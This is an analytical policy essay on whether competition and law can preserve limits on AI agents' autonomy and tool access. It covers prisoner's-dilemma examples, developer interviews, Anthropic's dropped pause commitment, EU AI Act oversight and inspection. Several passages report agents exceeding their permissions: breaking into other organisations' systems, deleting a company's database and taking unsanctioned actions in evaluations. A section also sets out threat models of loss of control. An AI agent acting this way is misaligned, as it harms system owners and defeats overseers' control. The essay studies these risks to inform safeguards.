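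Restricting tools works less well for a general-purpose agent. A programming agent has to run code, and many of its customers need it to install software from the internet. The developer no longer has to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, but must still separate dangerous actions from useful ones, and both may involve the same commands. Actions are somewhat easier to separate, because an operator can specify an allowed website or a spending cap exactly, whereas nobody can draw a precise boundary between safe and dangerous biology. But for open-ended tasks, a limit tight enough to stop a determined user would also prevent a good deal of legitimate work.

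Permissions that are safe for a weak model may be unsafe for a stronger one, so the claim that the limits bind "whatever the model knows" is also too strong. An operator can design a limit without considering what the model knows, but has to consider it when deciding how strong the limit should be.

Limits on an AI system's actions also don't restrict its advice, so when a person is directing the misuse, a system that is blocked from taking an action can still tell them how to do it. The developer is then back to the original problem of separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge.

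The two approaches can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Filtering reduces what a model can explain, and restricting web access makes it harder for the model to find the missing material. The combination is most promising for a hosted model with a narrow purpose, such as an assistant for a company's accounts department, whose users need neither virology nor the open web. A vaccine laboratory needs both, so it would have to rely mainly on vetting its staff and supervising its agent.

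## Do economic incentives defeat the limits?

Economic incentives mainly threaten limits that make an AI agent wait for a person or that block work customers would pay for. But a rule that keeps a billing agent out of the payroll system costs almost nothing, so few companies have a reason to drop it.

Some experts in the 2024 survey expected companies to resist the limits or look for ways around them. Either response would reduce the benefit in the formula s × c × e. The value of c falls if customers switch to a less restricted product, and e falls if a developer keeps a limit in name but loosens it in practice.

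### How competition can loosen limits

The argument that economic incentives defeat the limits starts with labour costs. A business that pays somebody to supervise an agent saves less on labour, so it will pay more for an agent that needs less supervision. A developer that refuses to sell such an agent loses customers to developers that sell one. Each developer therefore has a reason to loosen its limits whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that they all kept them.

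Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each earn £100 million a year while both keep their limits. A developer that loosens its limits earns £10 million more because its agents save customers more work. It also takes £30 million of business from its rival if the rival keeps its limits. But its agents cause accidents, which cost it £15 million a year on average and cost its rival another £15 million because customers come to distrust AI agents in general. The accidents also do £40 million of harm to people outside both companies.

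The developers' yearly profits, in millions of pounds, would be:

| | B keeps its limits | B loosens its limits |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its limits | A 100, B 100 | A 55, B 125 |
| A loosens its limits | A 125, B 55 | A 80, B 80 |

Whatever B does, A earns £25 million more by loosening its limits. The same is true for B, so both loosen them and each earns £80 million instead of £100 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public also suffers £80 million of harm a year that neither company pays for.

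Liability could change the result. If courts made each developer pay for the £40 million of harm its agents do to outsiders, loosening the limits would leave it £15 million worse off, and both developers would keep them. Partial liability would also work if each developer had to pay more than £25 million. If victims could prove only half their losses, a developer would still gain £5 million by loosening its limits.

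Liability is less effective against catastrophes. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a £40 billion disaster also costs an average of £40 million a year, but a company worth £5 billion can't pay more than £5 billion. Its expected bill would be only £5 million a year, so it would still loosen its limits. Compulsory insurance might help, because the insurer would have a reason to insist on limits, but insurers may be unwilling to cover such a rare and enormous loss.

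A shared rule can penalize violations before an accident happens. In the example, the expected penalty would have to exceed £25 million. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the fine would have to be more than £50 million.

The developers might keep their limits without any law, because they compete year after year. Suppose each keeps its limits until the other loosens, then loosens its own for good. The first to loosen gains £25 million that year and loses £20 million in every later year. Keeping the limits is the better choice for a company that values £1 of next year's profit at 56p or more today. But this only works if each company can see what the other is doing. It can easily tell whether a rival's agent browses the web, but not how suspicious an action must be before the rival's monitor steps in. The arrangement would also fail if a company expected a one-year lead to win it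 the whole market.

Real developers may not face a prisoner's dilemma. If accidents cost the developer itself £45 million a year, it would keep its limits without any law or agreement, because loosening them brings in at most £40 million. Much therefore depends on how the extra sales compare with the developer's own losses.

### The older debate about tools and agents

People were arguing about whether AI should act or only advise long before companies sold AI agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the institute had neglected a safer option, AI that only advises, which he called tool AI.

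Tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool reports the answer, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all software, and that they could probably do the same with far more advanced AI.

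Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This doesn't explain why developers would resist the temptation. Karnofsky comes close to admitting that somebody would have to stop them, as the shared rule stops them in the example with two developers.

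Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a world of tool AIs would be unstable because people who used agents would outcompete those who didn't. One reason is that keeping a person involved limits speed. Under Amdahl's law, if a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a process takes, improving the rest can make it at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of those decisions.

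The same principle implies that the pressure to remove the person grows as AI improves. Suppose an agent works on a job for 50 minutes and a person spends another ten minutes approving its steps. Removing the approvals would cut the total time by 17%, from 60 minutes to 50. If a better model did the agent's share in five minutes and the approvals still took ten, removing them would cut the total by 67%, from 15 minutes to five. A company that is content with its approval process this year may therefore want to drop it after the next upgrade.

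Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an AI system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and when to consult a database. An agent can behave like a tool by taking no action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, given enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. This is a good argument for letting AI systems look things up and manage their own calculations, but a much weaker one for letting them make payments or control pumps, which would do little to improve their reasoning.

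Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Researchers studying very advanced AI had usually imagined a single rational agent, an idea first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking about a collection of AI services instead, which allows some services to act while others only advise.

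The market has since moved towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, claims that AI companies are making their systems more agentic because "it makes business sense" and users want it. Feng and colleagues suggest that testing practices contribute too, because the standard benchmarks mainly measure how accurately agents complete tasks by themselves. Developers may get little credit on these benchmarks for an agent that sensibly stops to consult its user.

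Karnofsky was largely right about the engineering, since operators can still restrict an agent to proposing actions. But Gwern's essay better predicted what companies would choose to sell.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues expect that even organisations that restrict their agents carefully at first will relax the restrictions as agents become more capable and more profitable to use. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system is capable enough to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong, and either has the access it would need or could obtain it by itself.

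People might create this state by misjudging a system, accepting more risk in return for more useful work, or trying to keep up with competitors. A system might also create it by exploiting weaknesses to gain access nobody meant it to have. After that, a loss of control would need only a trigger, such as misalignment (goals that differ from what people intended) or an ordinary malfunction. Solving misalignment would therefore not be enough, because nobody can rule out every malfunction in advance.

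Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control. But a loss of control is close to inevitable only if the yearly risk doesn't keep falling. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the risk were 1% every year, the total risk would be about 10% over ten years and 40% over 50 years. If better safeguards halved the yearly risk every decade, the total would never rise above about 18%.

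The argument is theoretical, and Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely any of this is. They recommend trying to avoid the state of vulnerability, although they think economic and strategic pressures make avoiding it implausible. If society reaches that state, they recommend several layers of safeguards, including strict monitoring and emergency plans. Their pessimism about limits on access depends on their forecast that organisations will keep giving agents more access.

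### Are organisations giving agents more freedom?

Large companies are using more agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up its use of agents in at least one function, compared with 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The 40% figure is based on 595 respondents, so its margin of error is only about four percentage points.

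In these figures, "scaling" measures only how widely a company uses agents. A company can double its number of agents while giving each one very narrow permissions, so the figures don't show that companies are loosening limits.

Financial returns have not grown as fast as the use of agents. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings (before interest and tax) to AI, about the same share as the year before. Companies may be expanding their use of agents because they fear falling behind, which would fit the competition argument. But the benefits may also be real and slow to appear in earnings, since 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive.

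The first step of the competition argument, that autonomy saves labour, has only modest support so far. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. But 39% now expect a reduction in the coming year, and managers may buy agents based on expected savings.

About one in five respondents said that running costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. These costs slow the spread of agents, but they may also weaken safeguards. Monitoring an agent takes computing power, so a company could reduce its AI bill by monitoring less.

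The best evidence in the survey against a simple conflict between profit and limits comes from 92 respondents, about 6% of those whose organisations use AI. They attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and said it had brought significant value. Tinkoff and colleagues found that their organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions. They were also more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output, and much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions.

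So companies can profit from agents while restricting them. But the survey can't show that the restrictions helped them make money. A company with many agents has more to guard against, and all the answers came from the companies' own staff.

Staff shortages can weaken human oversight even without competition for customers. MeriTalk (2026), a news outlet that covers government technology, reports that two American officials disagreed about such oversight in October. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said that a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited support from contractors. He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

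Rojas still wanted to limit agents. He thought they should have minimal privileges, fewer than those of the employees using them, and that agencies should monitor their networks continuously. He would reduce constant human involvement and rely more on other limits that take less staff time. This seems sensible if people who approve hundreds of actions soon stop checking them properly.

### What developers of agents do

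For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams about the risks of their agents. The developers ranked five risks relevant to their product. They then described one risk their team had tried to reduce, including its causes, its consequences and the controls they used.

Twelve of the 35 described a trade-off between controls and performance. One said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Ten said safety work competes with other business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. These comments support the idea that companies lose some commercial value when they limit their agents.

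The most common complaint, from 22 developers, was the engineering cost of building and maintaining the controls. If limits fail because every team has to build its own controls, ready-made ones could make a large difference without any change in the law. Better software would not help much if the problem were that customers dislike the limits.

The developers were already restricting their agents. Fifteen had made an agent less adaptable, for example by fixing some of its steps or the form of its answers. One had turned an agent into a "predefined workflow". Nine controlled which data or tools an agent could use, and one of these described a rule against combining a confidential sales database with Google Search. Seven required people to confirm or revise the agent's actions.

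Many of these limits made the product better. An agent that behaves unpredictably is hard to debug and hard to trust, and one developer considered an agent with a success rate below 80% actively harmful to its user's system. When Lee and colleagues asked what made a risk important, 14 developers mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 user adoption, 12 failures after release and 11 regulation.

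Limits that exist because agents are unreliable may not last once agents improve. If an agent's failure rate falls from 20% to 0.1%, customers may see no commercial need for approvals or fixed steps. These limits may still be needed for safety, because one of the remaining failures could do enormous damage.

The developers also paid less attention to harms that had less bearing on the product's success, such as effects on privacy and jobs. Fifteen said that some risks came from other teams' components or fell outside their responsibility. Similarly, in the example with two developers, neither company had a financial reason to prevent the £40 million of harm to outsiders.

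The study covers one large company that has its own AI ethics board, and Lee and colleagues chose people who had already worked on reducing risks. A start-up with less money and no such board might restrict its agents less. Twelve developers described a trade-off, but the other 23 may have seen one too, because the counts only record who raised a subject in an interview.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

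Anthropic is the clearest case of a company loosening a safety commitment and giving competition as a reason. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability threshold. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

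Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. GovAI describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on every leading developer, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

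This reasoning is almost the same as in the example with two developers. But a company's explanation of its own decision is imperfect evidence of its motives, and competition may not have been the only reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to halt if a model crossed a threshold, unless it could be certain that the model was safe, and a company might reasonably want more flexibility. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, fix shortcomings and become more transparent and accountable.

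Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) formally addresses competition. It includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors", and Anthropic kept both in version 3.4, from July 2026. Separating industry-wide recommendations from a company's own commitments makes sense if the company believes that some precautions are worth taking only when its rivals take them too.

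According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulatory input. Their statements are some evidence that each of these competitors would accept a slower pace if the other had to follow it, but the evidence is weak because a chief executive can call for a shared rule without giving anything up while no such rule exists.

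The promise to pause also carried far more commercial risk than most limits on autonomy and tools. A company that stops developing its best model may lose its market position, while one that restricts an agent's access to a customer's bank account may lose nothing. Anthropic's decision is therefore good evidence that competition can defeat a promise to stop, but weak evidence about whether it would defeat narrow permissions.

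OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own work later in 2026 after their agents attacked or broke into other organisations' systems, though no law appears to have required the pauses. This also complicates the competition argument, whose simplest version would not predict such pauses. However, the pauses were mostly short, and customers generally kept the products they were paying for.

### Which limits do incentives support?

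A company has good commercial reasons to restrict its agents when it would itself suffer from their mistakes. A narrower access token would have prevented the PocketOS accident at almost no cost. Companies that have had such an accident, or have read about one, need little persuasion to check their tokens.

Buyers can also demand limits. One of the IBM developers prioritized the risk of exposing personal data to outside tools because clients always worried about it. Another explained that clients in regulated or high-stakes fields needed a record of each step an agent took. An insurer could also charge more to cover an agent that can make unlimited payments than to cover one with a daily cap.

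But buyers and insurers can reward only what they can verify. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would describe how an agent behaves and how much it involves its user. A hospital could then compare two products without relying on their makers' claims. Certificates would also let developers see whether their rivals were keeping to their limits. The informal arrangement in the two-developer example depends on this. The certificates would have to be hard to game, and a developer could still change its product after receiving one.

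Many jobs don't require much autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest that agents at the lowest level, where the user remains in charge, suit expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences or someone has to be legally accountable. People learning a skill may also prefer an agent that leaves part of the work to them. In these cases, a developer can sell a restricted agent because of its limits.

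Even a company that would bear all the harm itself may be right to drop a poorly designed limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent takes 1,000 actions a month, one of which would do £5,000 of damage. If an employee on £30 an hour spends two minutes approving each action, the approvals cost £1,000 a month. At the 13.6% success rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the approvals would prevent an average of only £680 of damage a month. The company would do better to have the employee spend ten minutes on each of the 50 most consequential actions, which would cost £250. If the harmful action were always among those 50 and the employee caught it half the time, the company would avoid an average of £2,500 of damage a month.

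Incentives therefore affect each limit differently, depending on what it costs and who would suffer without it:

| Limit | Main cost | Who suffers most without it | Effect of incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow access for an agent with one job | Some work to set up | The company using the agent | Support it |
| Spending caps, and approval of large or irreversible actions | Occasional delays | The company using the agent | Mostly support it |
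| Approval of every action | Constant staff time | The company using the agent | Threaten it |
| A short limit on unsupervised work | Interruptions, which matter more as agents improve | The company and outsiders | Threaten it increasingly |
| No code execution or web access for general-purpose agents | Lost customers | Often outsiders | Threaten it strongly |
| A pause in developing a new model | Lost position in the market | Mostly outsiders | Threaten it most if rivals continue |

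The table describes tendencies, and a large enough accident could change any of them. A developer whose agent caused a disaster might lose more customers than it gained by removing a limit. But companies may underestimate rare disasters until one happens, and a small company may not survive long enough to learn from it.

Directed misuse is harder for the market to prevent than malfunction or hijacking. When a developer stops a paying customer from using an agent to attack a water company, most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. The developer still wants to protect its reputation and may face lawsuits if it is careless. Those motives are weaker when investigators can't tell whose model the attacker used, and they hardly exist for someone who releases an open-weight model anonymously.

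## Can law make the limits binding?

Law could make limits on autonomy and tool use binding for companies that run agents in power, water and similar services, because regulators can find those companies and inspect their equipment. The limits would be much harder to enforce against someone who downloads a model and uses it in secret. Legislators have written few such limits so far. Most AI rules require companies to assess risks, report incidents and arrange human oversight, but let them decide what their agents may do.

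### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, border control and some infrastructure. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee these systems during use, with oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to override the system or halt it in a safe state, for example with a stop button.

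The article requires oversight to match the level of autonomy but doesn't limit autonomy. A company can run a highly autonomous agent if its staff can monitor it and step in. That helps when staff have hours to notice slow pumps, but a stop button would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but awareness does little to stop people from approving actions out of habit. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

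Article 14 contains one firm limit on action. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the company using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Legislators could adapt this rule to require two engineers to confirm any chemical dose that an agent proposes.

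The high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They were postponed partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Until there is a standard for oversight, a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about how much oversight is "commensurate" with a given agent's autonomy.

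### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk?

Many agents in power and water companies may never become subject to Article 14. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for a system to fall into the critical-infrastructure category. It must be intended for use as a "safety component". It must help to manage or operate digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity, so the same agent at a company without that designation is outside the category.

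A safety component has to protect infrastructure directly from physical harm. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* counts an AI pressure sensor in a water network as a safety component but excludes a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance. It accepts that a malfunction in a system that forecasts electricity grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability and the supply of power, but excludes the system because its link to the harm is too indirect.

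The water plant agent described earlier predicts pump failures and saves money by pumping when electricity is cheap. The draft guidelines exclude systems that merely optimise cost or efficiency, so this agent might fall outside the high-risk category even with full control of the pumps. The Commission could decide otherwise, since it excluded one traffic tool partly because the tool doesn't directly trigger any changes, and this agent does. But a utility could plausibly read the draft as covering its pressure sensor but not the agent that runs its pumps. The draft also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity, which might leave out a defensive agent that can disconnect equipment.

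The category depends on a system's intended purpose, so it can miss systems that are dangerous because of what they can access. An office assistant that finds a working password for the control system is dangerous even though nobody intended it to operate a pump.

The rules also exempt systems already in use before December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. Legal 500 notes that this test applies to each type and model, which seems to mean that later copies of an unchanged product would be exempt too. A company therefore has a reason to install its agent before the deadline. The exemption's reach will depend largely on whether replacing an agent's language model with a stronger one counts as a significant change.

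### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can show that they meet their safety duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are legally binding, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

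The Code's list of possible sources of risk includes a model's level of autonomy and its access to tools, computing power and physical systems. A developer that signs the Code must consider these when it looks for risks. The Code also suggests new affordances as one possible trigger for further tests.

It doesn't require developers to withhold any particular tool. None of its eight examples of safety measures limits tools or unsupervised work. The closest example is staged access, in which a developer might at first admit only vetted users and hold back the model's parameters, then widen access as it learns how people use the model.

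Under the Code's strongest provision, a developer may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them before going ahead, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Because the provision covers development and use, it applies to agents that a company runs only for its own research. Most of the 2026 incidents involved such agents. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. One developer might therefore respond to a risk by removing web access, while another might argue that a monitor is enough.

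The Code covers models, not the products that other companies build with them. Samwald and colleagues want developers to consider the software around a model as far as they can foresee it, but a developer can't set the permissions that a water company gives its agent. If that agent isn't high-risk, neither the Code nor Article 14 limits what it may do.

### Reporting rules in the United States

California's SB 53 also works mainly through disclosure. According to Stix and colleagues, it requires developers of the most advanced models to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, likewise focuses on safety plans and incident reports. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

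A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. The bill's definition of loss of control includes cases where a system operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Several of the 2026 incidents would qualify, although the agents did little lasting damage. A definition this broad is useful for collecting reports but would be a poor basis for penalties, because nearly every company with an agent would eventually break the rule.

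Reports can still lead to limits. A regulator that learns of 20 accidents involving broad access tokens has good grounds for requiring narrower ones. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who wrote up the Singapore meeting, observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This supports requiring some well-understood limits now rather than waiting for research to produce better ones.

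### Two ways to write a limit

Suppose a legislature wants to go further and restrict what agents do. It could ban a function:

*Rule A: No company may supply an AI agent that browses the web or runs code unless a person approves each step.*

Or it could forbid a dangerous combination:

*Rule B: No organisation may let an AI agent that reads outside text change the settings of equipment supplying the public with water, gas or electricity, unless a person approves the change or a separate device keeps it within safe limits.*

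The rules have different effects on the same cases:

| Case | Rule A (function) | Rule B (scenario) |
|---|---|---|
| An agent compares hotels and books a holiday | Restricts it, for little benefit | Allows it |
| A water company's agent reads contractors' emailed reports and sets pump speeds | Misses it, since it neither browses nor runs code | Restricts it |
| A programming agent deletes a company's database | Restricts it, though the approver may not notice the danger | Misses it |
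| A utility's office agent finds a password for the control system | Catches it only if it browses or runs code | Forbids the access, but the utility may not know about it |
| A criminal attacks a utility with an open-weight model | Has little effect, since the criminal builds the harness | Has no effect on the criminal's agent |
| A chatbot explains how to make something dangerous | Misses it | Misses it |

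Rule A is easier to apply because anybody can see whether a product browses the web. But it would annoy millions of customers and still wouldn't cover the agent at the water company. Rule B costs most businesses nothing, but nobody drafting a rule about public utilities would have thought of PocketOS.

The best approach is probably a short list of forbidden combinations that a regulator can extend after accidents, and a general duty of least privilege for agents with access to important systems. Legislators have banned a function in particular circumstances before. The EU bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with some exceptions, but allows it elsewhere.

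To avoid the gap in the EU's definition of a safety component, Rule B should cover any agent that can change the settings, whatever its owner intended it to do. It should also place the duty on the utility, since the developer may not know that its model is connected to a pump.

A utility might then try to escape the duty by hiring a contractor to run the agent. The Commission's guidelines of 12 November 2026 on labelling AI-generated content suggest a way to prevent this. They define a "deployer" as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. *Label Me This* (2026), an article about the guidelines by the law firm Jones Walker, adds that fraudsters are the least likely to apply a label. A limit on agents has the same weakness if it depends on the cooperation of someone who wants to do harm.

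### What could an inspector check?

An inspector enforcing Rule B could examine the agent's configuration and credentials, read its logs and run tests. The configuration and credentials provide the strongest evidence. The inspector can list every account the agent can use, then try to change a pump speed with the agent's credentials. If the controller rejects the command, that route is closed whichever model the company uses. One attempt per route is usually enough, because ordinary access controls produce the same result each time.

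A company could change an agent's settings the day after an inspection, so the rule should require a record of every change, stored where neither the agent nor its operators can edit it. Inspectors could also arrive unannounced.

Logs are less conclusive because rare violations are hard to find in a sample. Anthropic first found break-ins in about one in 23,500 evaluation runs. An inspector who read 300 random runs would have about a 1.3% chance of finding even one violation that rare. To have a 95% chance, the inspector would have to check about 70,000 runs, which is practical only with software, so companies would need to keep their logs in a form that an inspector's software can search.

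The AI Office has a similar problem with tests. Developers that sign the Code must give it at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. In AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, about 8% of runs included unsanctioned actions. Five random samples would have had about a one-in-three chance of including any of those runs. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Developers must also hand over any run that affected their conclusions, but the AI Office would have to rely on their judgement about which runs those were.

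The Code also requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe. The evaluators may publish their findings, and the developer can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These tests can show that an agent tends to exceed its instructions, but finding out whether it has access to a pump requires inspecting the company that uses it.

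An inspector could easily miss an agent that an employee runs through a personal account. The pump controller's list of authorised users would be a better place to look than the company's list of approved software.

### How much of the risk would be covered?

Even a law that applies to everybody can't guarantee a high value of c, the share of harm on systems that comply, because some people will break it.

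A well-enforced rule could bring c close to 1 for malfunction and hijacking at large utilities. A water company has a known address, fixed equipment and customers who notice when the water stops. Even if it uses an open-weight model, the company is still responsible for the harness and the credentials. Coverage would be lower if the rule exempted small utilities or older systems, as the EU's high-risk rules may do.

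Rules for a few developers can affect many users. In *AI Act Documents*, the Code's lead drafters said they had assumed that the safety duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. The Act presumes that these duties apply to a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the lead drafters warned that this threshold might soon stop working as intended. *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems* found that the 166 experts it questioned in 2024 generally supported using several types of threshold but disagreed about the role of training compute.

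A threshold based on training is particularly poorly suited to limiting what a model does, because the same model can answer questions in one product and control equipment in another. A smaller model below the threshold could still do a lot of damage if somebody gave it the password to a control system.

Coverage is worst for directed misuse, because people who run open-weight models can ignore the limits in a developer's own product. A developer could decline to publish its model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Code partly reflects this reasoning by exempting a model from its security requirements if somebody has already published a more capable one, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

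*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes controls earlier in the chain. Governments would track advanced AI chips, developers would protect their models from theft, and companies would block malicious use, much as states control fissile material and screen DNA orders. Chip controls might prevent a criminal group from running thousands of agents at once. They would do less against one agent on a few ordinary processors, and protection against theft does nothing about models that developers publish deliberately.

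### What is a delay worth?

Limits on hosted models still delay attackers who have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts the general lag at about 4 months, and AISI puts two leading Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks.

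A delay this short has only a modest direct effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c for attackers is 0.8 until an open-weight equivalent appears and 0.2 afterwards, and that attacks would be spread evenly over three years. With a four-month lag, c averages about 0.27. With the earlier attacker values of s = 0.7 and e = 0.8, the limits would reduce harm by about 15%, compared with 11% with no lag. A 12-month lag would raise the reduction to 22%.

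The delay is worth more if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. Suppose they fix half of the remaining weaknesses every h months. After a delay of L months, the share left for attackers is:

share left = 0.5^(L/h)

| Delay | Software that companies can patch quickly (h = 2 months) | Plant equipment that they replace slowly (h = 24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 89% |
| 7 months | 9% | 82% |
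| 12 months | 2% | 71% |

The values of h are invented, but the contrast is probably realistic. Four months is long enough to patch much modern software and distribute the patches, but a water company may need years to replace an old controller. Much of biological defence is slow too. Governments can't build vaccine factories or require every DNA supplier to screen its orders in four months, so a short delay helps less there, unless somebody has already done most of the preparation.

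Defenders can use the delay only if tiered access gives them the stronger model before attackers have an equivalent. They may have a lot to fix, since Bengio and colleagues report that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. If finding flaws gets faster while fixing them doesn't, h will rise and each month of delay will help defenders less.

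The delay repeats with every new generation of models, so defenders could regularly get a head start of a few months. But a law in Europe or the United States can't stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a strong model, and defenders lose that head start if the most capable model is open-weight.

### Would restrictions drive the work underground or abroad?

Some experts in the 2024 survey feared that restrictions would drive development underground. Past attempts to control dangerous research suggest that whether this happens depends heavily on what a government is trying to restrict.

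Cryptography is the most discouraging precedent. The United States classified it as a munition in 1954 and controlled its export. By the 1990s, anyone could get strong encryption from the internet, and campaigners printed algorithms in books and on T-shirts. American companies meanwhile had to sell weaker versions abroad. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech. In 2000, an appeals court took a similar view in another case, and the government lifted most of the restrictions.

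Open-weight models are like encryption software in that people can copy them easily and almost for free. A law against publishing them would face many of the same problems, and in the United States it might also face a constitutional challenge. A rule about what a utility connects to its pumps is different because it restricts how a company operates its equipment and leaves everyone free to publish.

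Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. Controls on materials have been more durable than controls on knowledge. A state needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and the facilities that produce them are hard to hide. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but they are much more common than enriched uranium and have far more legitimate uses.

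The treaties on chemical and biological weapons show how much inspection matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three groups by how much legitimate use they have and sets different rules for each, and inspectors check that members comply. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for about two decades. The ban led to secret work, though the Soviet Union might have pursued the weapons anyway. A limit on AI agents that nobody inspected would be vulnerable to the same kind of cheating.

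Scientists have sometimes restricted themselves successfully. In 1974, a group of researchers called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California the next year replaced the pause with precautions that became stricter as the experiments became more dangerous. Soviet scientists carried on during the pause, but researchers elsewhere had a strong reason to comply with the precautions, which let them resume their work. Companies may accept limits on agents more readily for the same reason if the limits also specify what companies may do.

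Pauses can also last longer than planned. In January 2012, scientists stopped some experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. They planned to wait 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The US government stopped funding some similar research in 2014 and didn't resume until 2017. Its pause directly covered only work that needed federal money, so privately funded laboratories could continue. If a government restricted only the AI agents it buys, it could act quickly and without a new law, but it would leave a similar gap.

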